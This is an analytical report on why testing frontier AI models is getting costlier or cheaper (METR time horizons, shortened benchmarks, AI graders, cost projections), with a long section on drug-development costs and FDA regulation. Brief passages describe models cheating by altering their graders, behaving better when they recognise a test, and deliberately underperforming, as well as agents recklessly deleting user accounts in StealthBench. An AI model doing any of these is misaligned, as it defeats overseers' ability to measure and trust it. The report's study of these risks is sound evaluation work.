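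Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's latest update, released on 20 November, includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. METR therefore can't yet leave the design of its tests to models. Open-ended tasks of this kind also need expert graders, which adds to H every time a new model takes the test.

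### How tight budgets can delay detection

If testers can't pay for the longest tasks, they may discover a dangerous ability late. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated this problem with METR's data. Bova first estimated that the computing cost of a model's attempt at a task rises roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a human.

Bova then defined a thorough evaluation as one whose tasks range from those the model solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time, with the same number of tasks for each doubling in length. When a model's horizon doubles, the whole range shifts to longer tasks, and each task costs twice as much. Bova assumed that horizons would double every seven months, METR's original estimate. The computing cost of a thorough evaluation would double at the same rate, growing about 380-fold in five years. The calculation leaves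 out falling computing prices, which could cancel much of that increase.

In the simulation, a tester who is short of money drops the longest tasks first. Suppose a thorough evaluation covers tasks from one hour to 64 hours. The longest task that the tester can afford is then

**T = 1 + s × (64 − 1) hours**

where s is the fraction of the full budget that is available. With half the budget, T is 32.5 hours. With a tenth, it is 7.3 hours. A modest cut removes only the top of the range, but that is where a tester would look for signs that the model had become dangerous.

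The danger threshold in the simulation was a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, about 12 days. (The paper prints "220 seconds" because the exponent lost its superscript.) Bova compared two ways of deciding whether a model had reached it. METR's method fits a curve, and the other uses a weighted score that gives more credit for success on harder tasks. Bova considers the weighted score closer to ordinary practice, in which testers set a threshold as a percentage of tasks solved.

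The weighted score can fail to flag a dangerous model if harder tasks are removed but the warning level stays the same. For example, a test has three levels of difficulty, worth 10, 20 and 30 points. A model at the danger threshold solves 80% of the easy tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 20% of the hard ones, so it scores 8 + 10 + 6 = 24, which the tester uses as the warning level. If a budget cut removes the hard tasks, the same model scores only 18 and will not set off the warning until it becomes considerably better at the medium tasks. If the medium tasks are removed too, the highest possible score is 10, so no model can reach the warning level.

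In Bova's simulations, the weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. With less money, detection came late or not at all. Curve fitting worked well even after deep budget cuts, because it accounts for each task's difficulty and can estimate a long horizon from results on shorter tasks.

This result is probably too favourable to curve fitting, because Bova generated the simulated results from the same kind of curve that the method fits. The simulation also used a fixed slope, whereas the slopes in METR's real data varied a good deal. With real models, METR's estimates became very uncertain once the suite ran short of hard tasks. Curve fitting also requires knowing how long each task takes a human. A tester who adopts it can spend less on computing but has to spend more on experts, so a higher F offsets part of the saving in R.

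### Costs that computing does not explain

Some test materials are expensive because criminals and governments want them too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said he would need to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments are rival bidders. ExploitBench, the browser test that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1, contains 41 flaws. At those prices, the unpublished flaws for a test of the same size would cost about $2 million to $4 million, not including the grading software.

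Flaws bought for testing would not stay useful for long, because once the software's maker discovers and repairs a flaw, it can no longer be used to test whether a model can find unknown ones. One frontier AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could search the open internet for new flaws by itself. If that works, there would be no need to buy flaws, but the model would be looking for weaknesses in software that people are using, which has its own dangers.

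Checking for cheating takes staff time. A model can sometimes earn a high score without doing the task, for example by altering the program that grades it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual inspection to flag suspicious runs, and then several people review each flagged run and settle its score. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 5% of 1,000 runs needed review and two people spent an hour on each, the work would take 100 hours per model. Review time is likely to grow as tasks get longer, because longer tasks produce longer records.

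Designers can prevent some cheating with a stricter grader. When a model finishes an AutoformBench task, the software copies only the model's proof files into a clean workspace, confirms that the theorem is unchanged and has two independent programs check the proof. This grader costs money to build but needs almost no human labour afterwards. The method works because a proof is either valid or not. Biology plans and research proposals have no such check, so testers of those abilities have to keep paying reviewers.

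Accidental flaws in a test can be as misleading as cheating. On the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. Abbas and colleagues have people read the records of new tests to check that a broken tool isn't making a model look weak. They also repeat manual checks whenever someone updates a test, which they describe as a substantial burden.

Models that recognise tests are harder to evaluate. METR states in its winter report that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and that they behave better in tests. It is considering very realistic simulations, though it does not know whether they are feasible. It is also exploring ways to detect when a model is thinking about being tested, either from its written reasoning or from its internal activity. A capable model might also hide an ability by failing on purpose, so METR now monitors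 for deliberate underperformance as well as cheating. The question sets of 2022 required none of this work, which would have to improve as models get better at telling tests from real use.

Uplift studies may also become harder to run, because they need a comparison group working without the model, and fewer people are willing to do that as models become more useful. When METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers refused to take part and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, so the raw results probably understated the benefit. Many were also running several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR now considers that study design unreliable and is looking for alternatives. Uplift trials in biology could have the same trouble recruiting, and researchers might have to pay participants more to work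 without AI.

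## The view that testing will get cheaper

The most expensive tests in the previous section measure the limits of the newest models, but testing for an ability that models already had last year costs far less than it did then. Researchers can also rank models using a small fraction of the questions in a large test, and AI systems now do much of the grading. If these savings grow faster than the tasks do, R and H in the cost identity will fall. F could fall too, once AI systems can write good tests.

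### The falling price of a fixed ability

The research group Epoch AI has tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this price has fallen by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

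Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the initial rate, a test run that cost $10,000 would cost about $130 a year later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Other researchers have found slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025. It attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that list prices per token, adjusted for the models' ability, fell by only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu's data did not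 establish that the price of a completed task fell.

These estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu covers the whole market, including models that are poor value. Zhu's figures for completed tasks rely on token counts that another organisation measured only once, in summer 2026, so they cannot test the 13-fold estimate. The three studies are good evidence that the cheapest way to get a fixed ability is becoming much cheaper, but weak evidence of how much a safety tester saves, because none of them priced a safety test.

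### Choosing fewer questions

Testers can also save money by asking fewer questions. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers found they could cut the computing needed for HELM, the large collection of question sets from 2022, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another project, tinyBenchmarks, replaced a 14,000-question exam with 100 questions and estimated the full score to within about 2%.

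To choose the questions, researchers first collect earlier models' answers to the whole test. They then use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. In the simplest version, if a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, the information that the answer gives about its ability is

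**I = p × (1 − p)**

The information a test question gives about a model's ability can be measured as p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so one question that the model gets right half the time provides about as much information as five that it almost always gets right. Large tests also contain groups of questions that the same models pass and the same models fail, so researchers can keep one question from each group and drop the others.

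The savings are much smaller for agents. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that earlier agents had passed 30–70% of the time, which removed 44–70% of the tasks. Agent tests often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and the software around the model affects which tasks the agent can solve. One science-coding test had only four tasks in the 30–70% range, too few for the method to work.

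The shorter tests ranked agents well. The best selection method put about nine in ten pairs of agents in the right order, even when Ndzomga checked the tests on agents built with unfamiliar software. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were less reliable. They accounted for 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest check but only 54% in a harder one. On a test of web browsing, predictions for agents with unfamiliar software were less accurate than giving every agent the average score.

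Ranking models is easier than measuring their exact scores because some errors cancel out. If a shortened test overstates every model's score by ten points, the order stays the same. But a developer that wants to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the score itself. Zhu found a similar problem after removing six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data. The ranking of models barely changed (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated rate of price decline changed substantially under two of three statistical treatments.

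Keeping only the tasks of medium difficulty also discards the hardest ones, which accounted for nearly all of the gap between the two best models in AutoformBench. A model that had just become able to build a dangerous cyberattack could score the same on the short test as one that still could not. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full test when models make a major jump in ability, as new flagship models often do.

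Rare behaviour also limits how far testing costs can fall. If a model does nothing harmful in n independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 runs without harm, while 300 such runs show only that it is below about 1%. Choosing situations that are likely to provoke the behaviour can help, but the tester has to know or guess what those situations are.

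A developer could save even more by predicting a score instead of running the test. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a system that predicts missing benchmark scores and estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different predictors disagree. A developer could use these estimates to decide which tests to run first. Predictions based on earlier models are less useful for ruling out an ability that no earlier model had.

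### Tests that AI systems run and grade

Some tests of realistic behaviour are already cheap. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested how AI agents behave when they look for security flaws. Its 14 scenarios used simulated online services, each with a flaw that an agent could demonstrate discreetly or recklessly. In one scenario, an agent could prove that it had gained too much access by creating a harmless test account or by deleting real users' accounts. Three AI judges read the complete record of each attempt and voted on whether the agent had been reckless.

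The 771 runs on eight models cost $345.42, or about 45 cents each including grading. The AI graders accounted for only $62. Human grading would have cost about $9,600, assuming 15 minutes per record at $50 an hour. AI grading can also get cheaper at close to the rate Roodman and Bye measured, because a tester who needs only a fixed level of skill from the grader can keep switching to cheaper models.

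The quality of the grading is less certain, because Dawson and Wood did not compare the verdicts with those of human experts. All three judges agreed on 88% of the records, and their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.834 out of a possible 1. But Dawson and Wood note that consistent judges are not necessarily accurate. Judges with similar training could make the same mistakes and so agree on wrong verdicts. All three judges were also among the eight models being tested.

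The $345 does not include the human work of designing the test. Dawson and Wood based the scenarios on 11 incidents from real security work, which they checked by hand. They also had trouble with models' safeguards. Claude Opus 5 refused to take part, and testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol required special access for cybersecurity researchers. Outside testers may have this problem more often as developers strengthen safeguards, even if the computing stays cheap.

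A more capable AI grader can cost much more. Grading PaperBench with o1, a larger OpenAI model than the usual grader, would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 for all 20 papers, instead of $66 a paper. OpenAI also offers a cheaper version of PaperBench that checks an agent's code without running it. This halves the cost of the agent's work and cuts grading to about $10 a paper, but the result no longer shows whether the code reproduces the paper's findings.

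AI systems cannot yet reliably design new tests. METR's researchers judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 result in which six recent models attempted real tasks from the group's own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees. For now, automation saves more on running and grading tests than on writing them, so it lowers R and H more than F.

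Better models could change this quickly. An AI system that could write a varied set of hard tasks, check that each was solvable and find errors in the grading software would replace much of the labour in F. But a model may have an unfair advantage on tests it helped to write. Developers could use a separate model to write the tests or have people check a sample of the tasks, though this would reduce the saving.

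### Why the newest model is still expensive to test

Customers benefit from falling prices by switching to cheaper models that are just as good, but a developer checking whether its new flagship is dangerous has to test that flagship, whatever it costs to run. In Zhu's data, the list prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Nearly all the gain to customers came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price.

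Cottier, another Epoch AI researcher, gave a similar warning in a short 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Cottier noted that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better on many tasks when more is spent on running them. A test with a small budget may therefore miss what a model can do. Cottier guessed that thorough and timely testing of new abilities could cost millions of dollars a year.

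The two price trends also affect how much harm a missed ability could do. A dangerous ability may at first require so much computing that few people can afford to use it. If the price then falls tenfold in a year, many more people will be able to. Cottier worries that anyone who skips the expensive test will have little warning before the ability becomes widely available. Falling prices make later tests cheaper, but they also make the early test more valuable.

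Gundlach and colleagues found that, on tests of science, mathematics and programming, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, but the cost of running the best-scoring model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Newer models were often larger and used more tokens to reason. If the price of computing falls to a tenth but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much computing, the higher score costs ten times as much as the old one did.

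Gundlach and colleagues found that across all models, good and bad, the average cost of a run rose on GPQA Diamond but stayed roughly flat on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. This suggests that better models do not always make the same test more expensive. But the SWE-bench data consist of only 21 prices from 19 models, and a few of the runs cost thousands of dollars. The analysis also leaves out newer agent tests, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as becoming prohibitively expensive.

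### What an hour of agent work costs

Whether long tasks will become unaffordable depends on how fast the price of an agent's work rises with its ability. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using the time horizons that METR measures. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the time the task takes a human. If a task takes a person two hours and costs $20 for an agent to complete, the agent's hourly cost is $10, however quickly it finishes.

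Ord used a METR chart that showed how each model's horizon grew as the spending limit per task increased. At first, extra spending lengthened the horizon considerably, but each curve eventually flattened. Ord found the point on each curve where the hourly cost was lowest, and a second point near the start of the flat part, where a 10% increase in spending lengthened the horizon by only 1%.

The lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Costs rose steeply near the models' limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 for two-hour tasks, the same as METR's figure for a human programmer. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

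Ord acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the costs of the newer OpenAI models from those of o1, an expensive predecessor. He also acknowledged that he had not plotted hourly costs against release dates, which would have been a more direct way to find a trend.

A 2026 reply used METR's records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. For each model, it took the successful runs on tasks close to the model's time horizon and divided the computing cost of each run by what a human would have charged for the same task. The median ratio for recent frontier models was about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

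The reply argues that Ord confused the spending limit per task with the cost of a typical task. A model's measured horizon depends partly on its success at tasks much longer than that horizon. GPT-5 could reach a horizon of one to two hours only if the spending limit was high enough for it to finish some tasks of four hours or more. Dividing that limit by the shorter horizon inflates the hourly cost. In the run data, GPT-5's median cost on the one-to-two-hour tasks it solved was $1.29, whereas Ord's method implied a budget above $10. Across the models, the method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

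The reply also reports horizons recalculated for a company that refuses to spend more than a small fraction of the human cost on any task, with runs above the limit counted as failures. Even with a limit of one thirty-second of the human cost, the horizons doubled about every three months. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that heavy spending explains most of the progress METR has measured.

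However, the 3% figure is probably too low for testers. It covers only successful runs, and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failures raised the costs of several early reasoning models, but not of most other models. METR also told Ord that it keeps runs going until performance stops improving, sometimes spending many times more than necessary to make sure. A business that only wants its work done could stop much sooner.

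The two sides disagree less about the cost of evaluation than they seem to. If an agent always costs 3% of what a human would, a task that takes a human seven times as long costs seven times as much to run. A constant hourly cost helps a company that wants to replace human work, but testing each generation on longer tasks still costs more. If Ord is right, the cost will rise even faster.

### A worked projection

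The reply's figure and METR's estimate that horizons double every 131 days allow a rough projection. At that rate, tasks become 2^(365/131), or about 6.9, times longer in a year. The projection assumes that a developer now tests its flagship model on 100 tasks that take a human eight hours each, and a year later replaces them with 100 tasks of 55 hours. It also assumes that human experts cost $100 an hour, that the model makes 1,000 runs at 3% of the human cost, and that three people attempt each task to provide human baselines.

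An eight-hour task costs $800 in human time. One model run costs 3% of that, or $24, so 1,000 runs cost $24,000. For 55-hour tasks, the same number of runs costs $165,000. The human baselines require 300 attempts, which cost $240,000 for the eight-hour tasks and $1.65 million for the 55-hour tasks. Each total in the table is the computing cost plus the model's share of the baseline cost. The totals exclude task writing, other expert work and delay.

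| Projected cost | 8-hour tasks | 55-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for one model | $24,000 | $165,000 |
| Human baselines for the whole suite | $240,000 | $1,650,000 |
| **Per model, suite serves eight models** | **$54,000** | **$371,000** |
| **Per model, suite serves two models** | **$144,000** | **$990,000** |
| Per model with AI estimates, suite serves eight | $27,000 | $186,000 |
| Per model with AI estimates, suite serves two | $36,000 | $248,000 |

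If only the task length changes, every row grows about 6.9-fold. The increase can be much larger if N, the number of models that share the suite, also falls. If the first suite serves eight models and its replacement serves two, the cost per model rises from $54,000 to $990,000, or about 18-fold. METR's January suite produced results for eight more models in 14 weeks, so a short-lived suite can still have a high N if its owner tests models from many companies. A developer that uses a private suite only on its own flagships may struggle to reach an N of two.

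The last two rows apply if AI systems estimate, at almost no cost, how long 90 of the tasks would take a person, and human experts attempt the other ten to check the estimates. If a developer makes this change during the year and N stays at eight, the cost per model rises from $54,000 to $186,000, or 3.4-fold. Even without human experts, computing would cost $165,000. A developer can make this change only once, and after that the cost would again grow in step with the tasks.

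The 3% estimate already reflects what each new model costs to run, including any gains in efficiency, so dividing these later computing costs by 13 for a year of falling prices would be a mistake. A year from now, a cheap model could get the same results on the eight-hour tasks for perhaps $2,000, but that would test the cheap model, not the new flagship.

The computing estimates could easily be too low. If half the runs failed and cost twice as much as the successful ones, roughly as in AutoformBench, the two computing bills would be $36,000 and $248,000. If hourly costs also doubled during the year, in line with Ord's concern, the second bill would be about $495,000. Including shorter tasks would lower the estimates, since not every task in a test suite has to be near the model's limit.

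All of these sums are small compared with the cost of training. Suppose the flagship costs $100 million to train now, and training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year. If the suite serves eight models, evaluation costs 0.054% as much as training now and 0.11% to 0.15% as much a year later. With AI estimates introduced during the year, the later share would be 0.05% to 0.08%. Evaluation could therefore become several times more expensive and still be almost as affordable for the developer.

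Without that saving, the share would double or nearly triple every year and reach 1% in about three to four years. By then, a single task would take a person between ten months and 16 years of full-time work, so nobody could collect human baselines for a new suite in time to use it. Testers would have to change their methods long before evaluation took up a large part of the training budget.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing about fourfold a year. At the third-quarter rate, the $990,000 evaluation would equal about 13 minutes of spending. Much of that computing serves customers, so this does not show how the cost of evaluation compares with the cost of training, but it does make it hard to believe that computing bills alone would stop a leading developer from testing its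 models.

Finding enough experts could be harder. The human baselines for the 55-hour suite would take 16,500 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person, compared with 2,400 hours for the eight-hour suite. A developer can finish sooner by hiring many people at once, but each attempt still takes about seven working days. The projection also assumes that people with the right skills are available for $100 an hour.

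## Did stricter approval make drugs costlier to develop?

The argument that safety requirements accumulate relies largely on medicine, where the cost of developing a drug rose for decades after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. But over the same decades, effective old drugs became cheap, and companies turned to diseases that are harder to treat. Either change could have raised development costs even if the FDA had kept its standards the same.

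In 2012, Scannell and colleagues named the falling efficiency of drug research Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards to contrast it with the exponential improvement of computer chips. By their count, approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar fell about 80-fold between 1950 and 2010, so spending per new drug grew by about 7.6% a year. Scannell's later essay *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* gives a 100-fold fall, which is what a halving every nine years would produce. The number of approvals did not decline, with the FDA approving 20 to 30 new drugs in a typical year, but companies spent far more to get each one.

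The measure counts drugs without accounting for their value. A Covid vaccine that protects billions of people counts as one approval, and so does a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life. An approval also meant more in 2010 than in 1955, because by then companies had to prove that their drugs worked. Some of the extra money therefore bought knowledge that doctors and patients had lacked.

### The four proposed causes

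Scannell and colleagues called their first cause "better than the Beatles", after the trouble a new band would have if the old records were free and people never tired of them. When a patent expires, other companies can sell the drug as a generic, often for about a tenth of the original price. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and more than 90% now. Scannell points out that companies launched nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. A new drug in either field has to compete with good, cheap ones, so companies have moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

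Good old drugs can also make trials bigger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who improve in the two groups. If 40% improve on a placebo and 60% on the first drug for a disease, the trial needs about 95 patients per group. If 65% improve on a later drug and the company has to show that it beats the first one, the trial needs about 1,470 per group. The second trial is 15 times as large, though the standard of proof is the same. The FDA often accepts a comparison with a placebo, but withholding a good treatment can be unethical, and insurers want to know whether the new drug is worth its higher price.

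The evidence for the second cause, the "cautious regulator", is mostly timing. The number of drugs per billion dollars dipped after the 1962 law and rose in the late 1990s, after the FDA began to charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Both changes are what one would expect if regulation mattered. But Scannell and colleagues attributed the later rise partly to new HIV drugs and partly to the FDA clearing a backlog of applications, which mostly shifts approvals between years. The decline had also begun before 1962. One law can explain a sudden drop, but regulation could explain a steady fall over 60 years only if standards kept tightening.

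Scannell later told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that he might rename this cause, because regulators probably reflect what society expects of them. In the 1950s, researchers treated many patients as "experimental material", which may have been very productive. Few people would want to return to that, and much of the cost of ending this practice comes from research ethics rather than from the FDA's standard for approval.

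The third cause is companies' habit of answering problems with more money and staff. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but research spending now exceeds profits. Returns on research stayed unusually high until about 2000, so companies could afford to overspend. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't show how much they wasted.

The last cause is that companies put too much faith in screening huge numbers of compounds against a single molecular target, which Scannell and colleagues called brute force. Sequencing DNA and testing compounds became vastly cheaper, yet the share of drugs that succeeded in human trials stayed flat for 50 years. About 90% of the projects that reach those trials fail, although presumably nearly all of them worked in animals or cells. Scannell's later work suggests that the quality of these animal and cell models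 matters more than the number of compounds. Raising the correlation between a model's results and human results by about 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times as many compounds.

Stricter approval standards also made poor laboratory models much more expensive. Before 1962 a company could sell a drug that was safe but ineffective, and it would have counted as a success in Eroom's law. Under the efficacy requirement such drugs counted as failures, and companies had to pay for the human trials that showed they didn't work.

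### Why estimates of the cost of a drug disagree

Eroom's law is based on a whole industry's spending divided by its output. Other researchers have estimated the cost of a single drug from the bottom up, and their estimates differ more than threefold.

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) multiplied the typical number of trials and patients by per-patient prices from thousands of contracts. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) used companies' public accounts to estimate the cost of keeping one patient in a trial for a month, then applied that estimate to 38 drugs approved in 2019. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) relied on confidential company data. According to *Rewiring Drug Research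 and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, Wouters and colleagues used reports to investors and got figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs approved from 2009 to 2018.

| Estimate, in millions of dollars | Direct cost | With failures | With failures and capital | Yearly cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sertkaya and colleagues, mean | 172.7 | 515.8 | 879.3 | 11% |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, median | 150 | not given | 708 | 8.1% |
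| Mulcahy and colleagues, mean | 369 | not given | 1,310 | 8.1% |
| DiMasi and colleagues, mean | not given | 1,395 | 2,558 | 10.5% |
| Wouters and colleagues, median | not given | not given | 985 | 10.5% |
| Wouters and colleagues, mean | not given | not given | 1,336 | 10.5% |

Inflation explains little of the gap, although the studies use dollars of slightly different years. Much of the gap comes from the choice of companies. DiMasi and colleagues studied 106 products from ten large firms, which tend to run more expensive trials, while Wouters and colleagues covered mostly small and mid-sized companies. DiMasi and colleagues also assumed that more drugs fail. Nobody outside the firms can check their data, and Love (2016), in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, describes DiMasi and his two colleagues as industry consultants.

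A few very expensive drugs also pull the averages up. When Mulcahy and colleagues left out two of their 38 drugs, the mean fell from $1.31 billion to $950 million, while the median fell by less than 10%. One of the two was a cancer drug that its maker was testing against many diseases at once. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical drug costs to develop, while the mean is a better guide to what the industry has to recover from sales.

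The growth rate of costs matters more than their level for judging the effect of regulation. DiMasi and colleagues found that costs had risen by 8.5% a year above inflation since their previous study. At that rate, costs double about every eight and a half years, close to the pace of Eroom's law. But Mulcahy and colleagues found that the cost per patient-month stayed roughly constant from 2014 to 2019, so any growth in cost per drug in those years had to come from more patients, longer trials or more failures.

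### How failures and waiting multiply the bill

A company that gets one drug approved has also paid for the candidates that failed. It has tied up money for years that investors could have put to work elsewhere, and the return they gave up is the cost of capital. Sertkaya and colleagues' method comes close to this formula, which adds up the stages of development:

**cost per approved drug = sum of (c / p) × e^(r × t)**

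For each stage, c is the cash cost of putting one candidate through it, p is the chance that a candidate entering it reaches the market, and t is the number of years from the stage's midpoint to approval. The cost of capital is r.

Laboratory and animal work, for instance, costs $11.8 million per candidate. Only 8.5% of candidates reach the market, so companies spend about $139 million on this work for each approved drug. They spend it an average of about eight and a half years before approval. At 11% a year, that wait multiplies the cost by about 2.5, to roughly $350 million.

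A regulator can therefore make drugs much more expensive without requiring another test. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the FDA review stage costs only $2.6 million in cash, but it lasts 16.2 months. During that time, the cost of capital grows on everything the company has already spent, which adds more than $100 million to the cost of an approved drug, not counting lost sales.

A higher bar for approval instead raises costs by lowering p. In these data, 65.5% of drugs that enter Phase 3 go on to FDA review. If a stricter standard lowered that figure to 55%, the cost per approved drug of all the work up to that point would rise by 19%, or about $86 million excluding the cost of capital. Trials would stay the same size, but more would fail. Studies that count only the tests a regulator orders miss both effects.

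### Who made trials more complicated

Trials have also become more elaborate. Markey, Howitt and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical trials are becoming more complex*, analysed 16,790 completed trials by the 100 most active sponsors (the companies that run trials). They ranked each trial by its number of patients, sites, countries, treatment groups, outcome measures and entry criteria, then combined the rankings into a score from 0 to 100, using the weights that best predicted how long a trial took.

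Over ten years the average score rose from the low 30s to the mid-40s. Scores for Phase 1 trials, which used to be simple safety checks, rose from the low 20s to the mid-30s. A score ten points higher is associated with a trial about a third longer. If the link were causal, the decade's rise would have lengthened trials by about 3% a year.

The link between trial complexity and duration may not be causal. Markey and colleagues built the complexity score to track duration, so the correlation is not an independent finding. The score also explains only 28% to 44% of the variation in duration, depending on the phase. Part of the increase came from a shift towards cancer drugs, which have always needed complicated trials. The researchers all worked for Boston Consulting Group, and their article recommends that companies regularly review the complexity of their trials. Still, scores for trials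 of the same disease ranged from the 20s to the 80s or 90s, so companies must have had a good deal of choice in how complex to make them.

Kenneth Getz of Tufts University has tried to find out who asks for the extra work. In *Improving Protocol Design Feasibility to Drive Drug Development Economics and Performance* (2014), he reports that a typical Phase 3 trial put each patient through 106 procedures in 2002 and 167 in 2012. The number of countries involved rose from 11 to 34. But the average number of patients fell from 729 to 597, so a demand for larger trials can't explain the growth.

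In a related study, companies sorted their own procedures by purpose. In Phase 3, 48% were "core" procedures, which supported the main measures of safety and efficacy. Another 18% were standard checks such as height, weight and medical history. "Required" procedures, for screening patients and complying with rules, made up 10% of procedures but 23% of the direct cost. The remaining 25% were "non-core" procedures, which served minor or exploratory aims.

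Getz did not sort the 2002 procedures in the same way, so the share of added procedures that regulators required is unknown, but it has an upper limit. Ten per cent of 167 is about 17 procedures. Even if companies had carried out no required procedures in 2002, those 17 would account for only 27% of the 61 added. Non-core procedures could account for as much as 68%. The 27% limit counts only procedures that companies labelled "required", however. Many core procedures exist because the FDA demands proof of efficacy, and a company that wanted a cheaper trial would have to drop or replace them.

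In a newer study, *Insights Informing Strategies for Optimizing the Collection of Clinical Trial Data*, Getz, Botto and colleagues (2025) asked 14 companies why they carried out non-core procedures in 105 trials. Requests from regulators accounted for 0.4% of non-core procedures in Phase 2 and 3.1% in Phase 3. Companies more often wanted extra safety data, material for exploratory research or data that might be useful later. Non-core procedures made up 16% of the Phase 3 total, so those requested by regulators came to about 0.5% of all Phase 3 procedures.

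Companies also add procedures that they guess a regulator will want. Leaving out a measurement that the FDA later asks for could delay a launch, while adding it costs little compared with the whole trial. In Smith and Getz's *A Case Study Assessment* (2023), companies said that about one in six non-core procedures met what they took to be a regulatory requirement or expectation. FDA reviewers classified 26% of procedures as non-core, compared with the companies' 18%, and companies had classified half of the reviewers' non-core procedures as core. The reviewers rated only 80 procedures from three trials, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that companies collect some data for the FDA that its reviewers consider non-core.

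Compliance may account for a growing share of trial procedures. Standard and required procedures together made up about 28% of the total in Getz's earlier data and 35% to 39% in the 2025 study, while the non-core share has fallen since 2020. Getz and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two samples because they contained different kinds of trials.

Regulators also change trials that have already been planned. Their requests caused 19% of the amendments in an earlier set of 3,410 trial plans, about as many as new safety information did. Phase 3 trials had 3.5 amendments on average, and each added about $500,000 and 61 days. If regulators also caused 19% of Phase 3 amendments, their requests added about $330,000 and 41 days to a typical trial. The money is small next to the $89.3 million that Sertkaya and colleagues estimate for Phase 3, so the delay probably matters more.

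### The break in the trend after 2010

The long decline stopped around 2010. Ringel and colleagues, including Scannell, reported in 2020 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had begun to rise modestly. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since around 2010, and in 2025 the FDA approved 46 new molecular entities and 10 new biologics, according to BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026).

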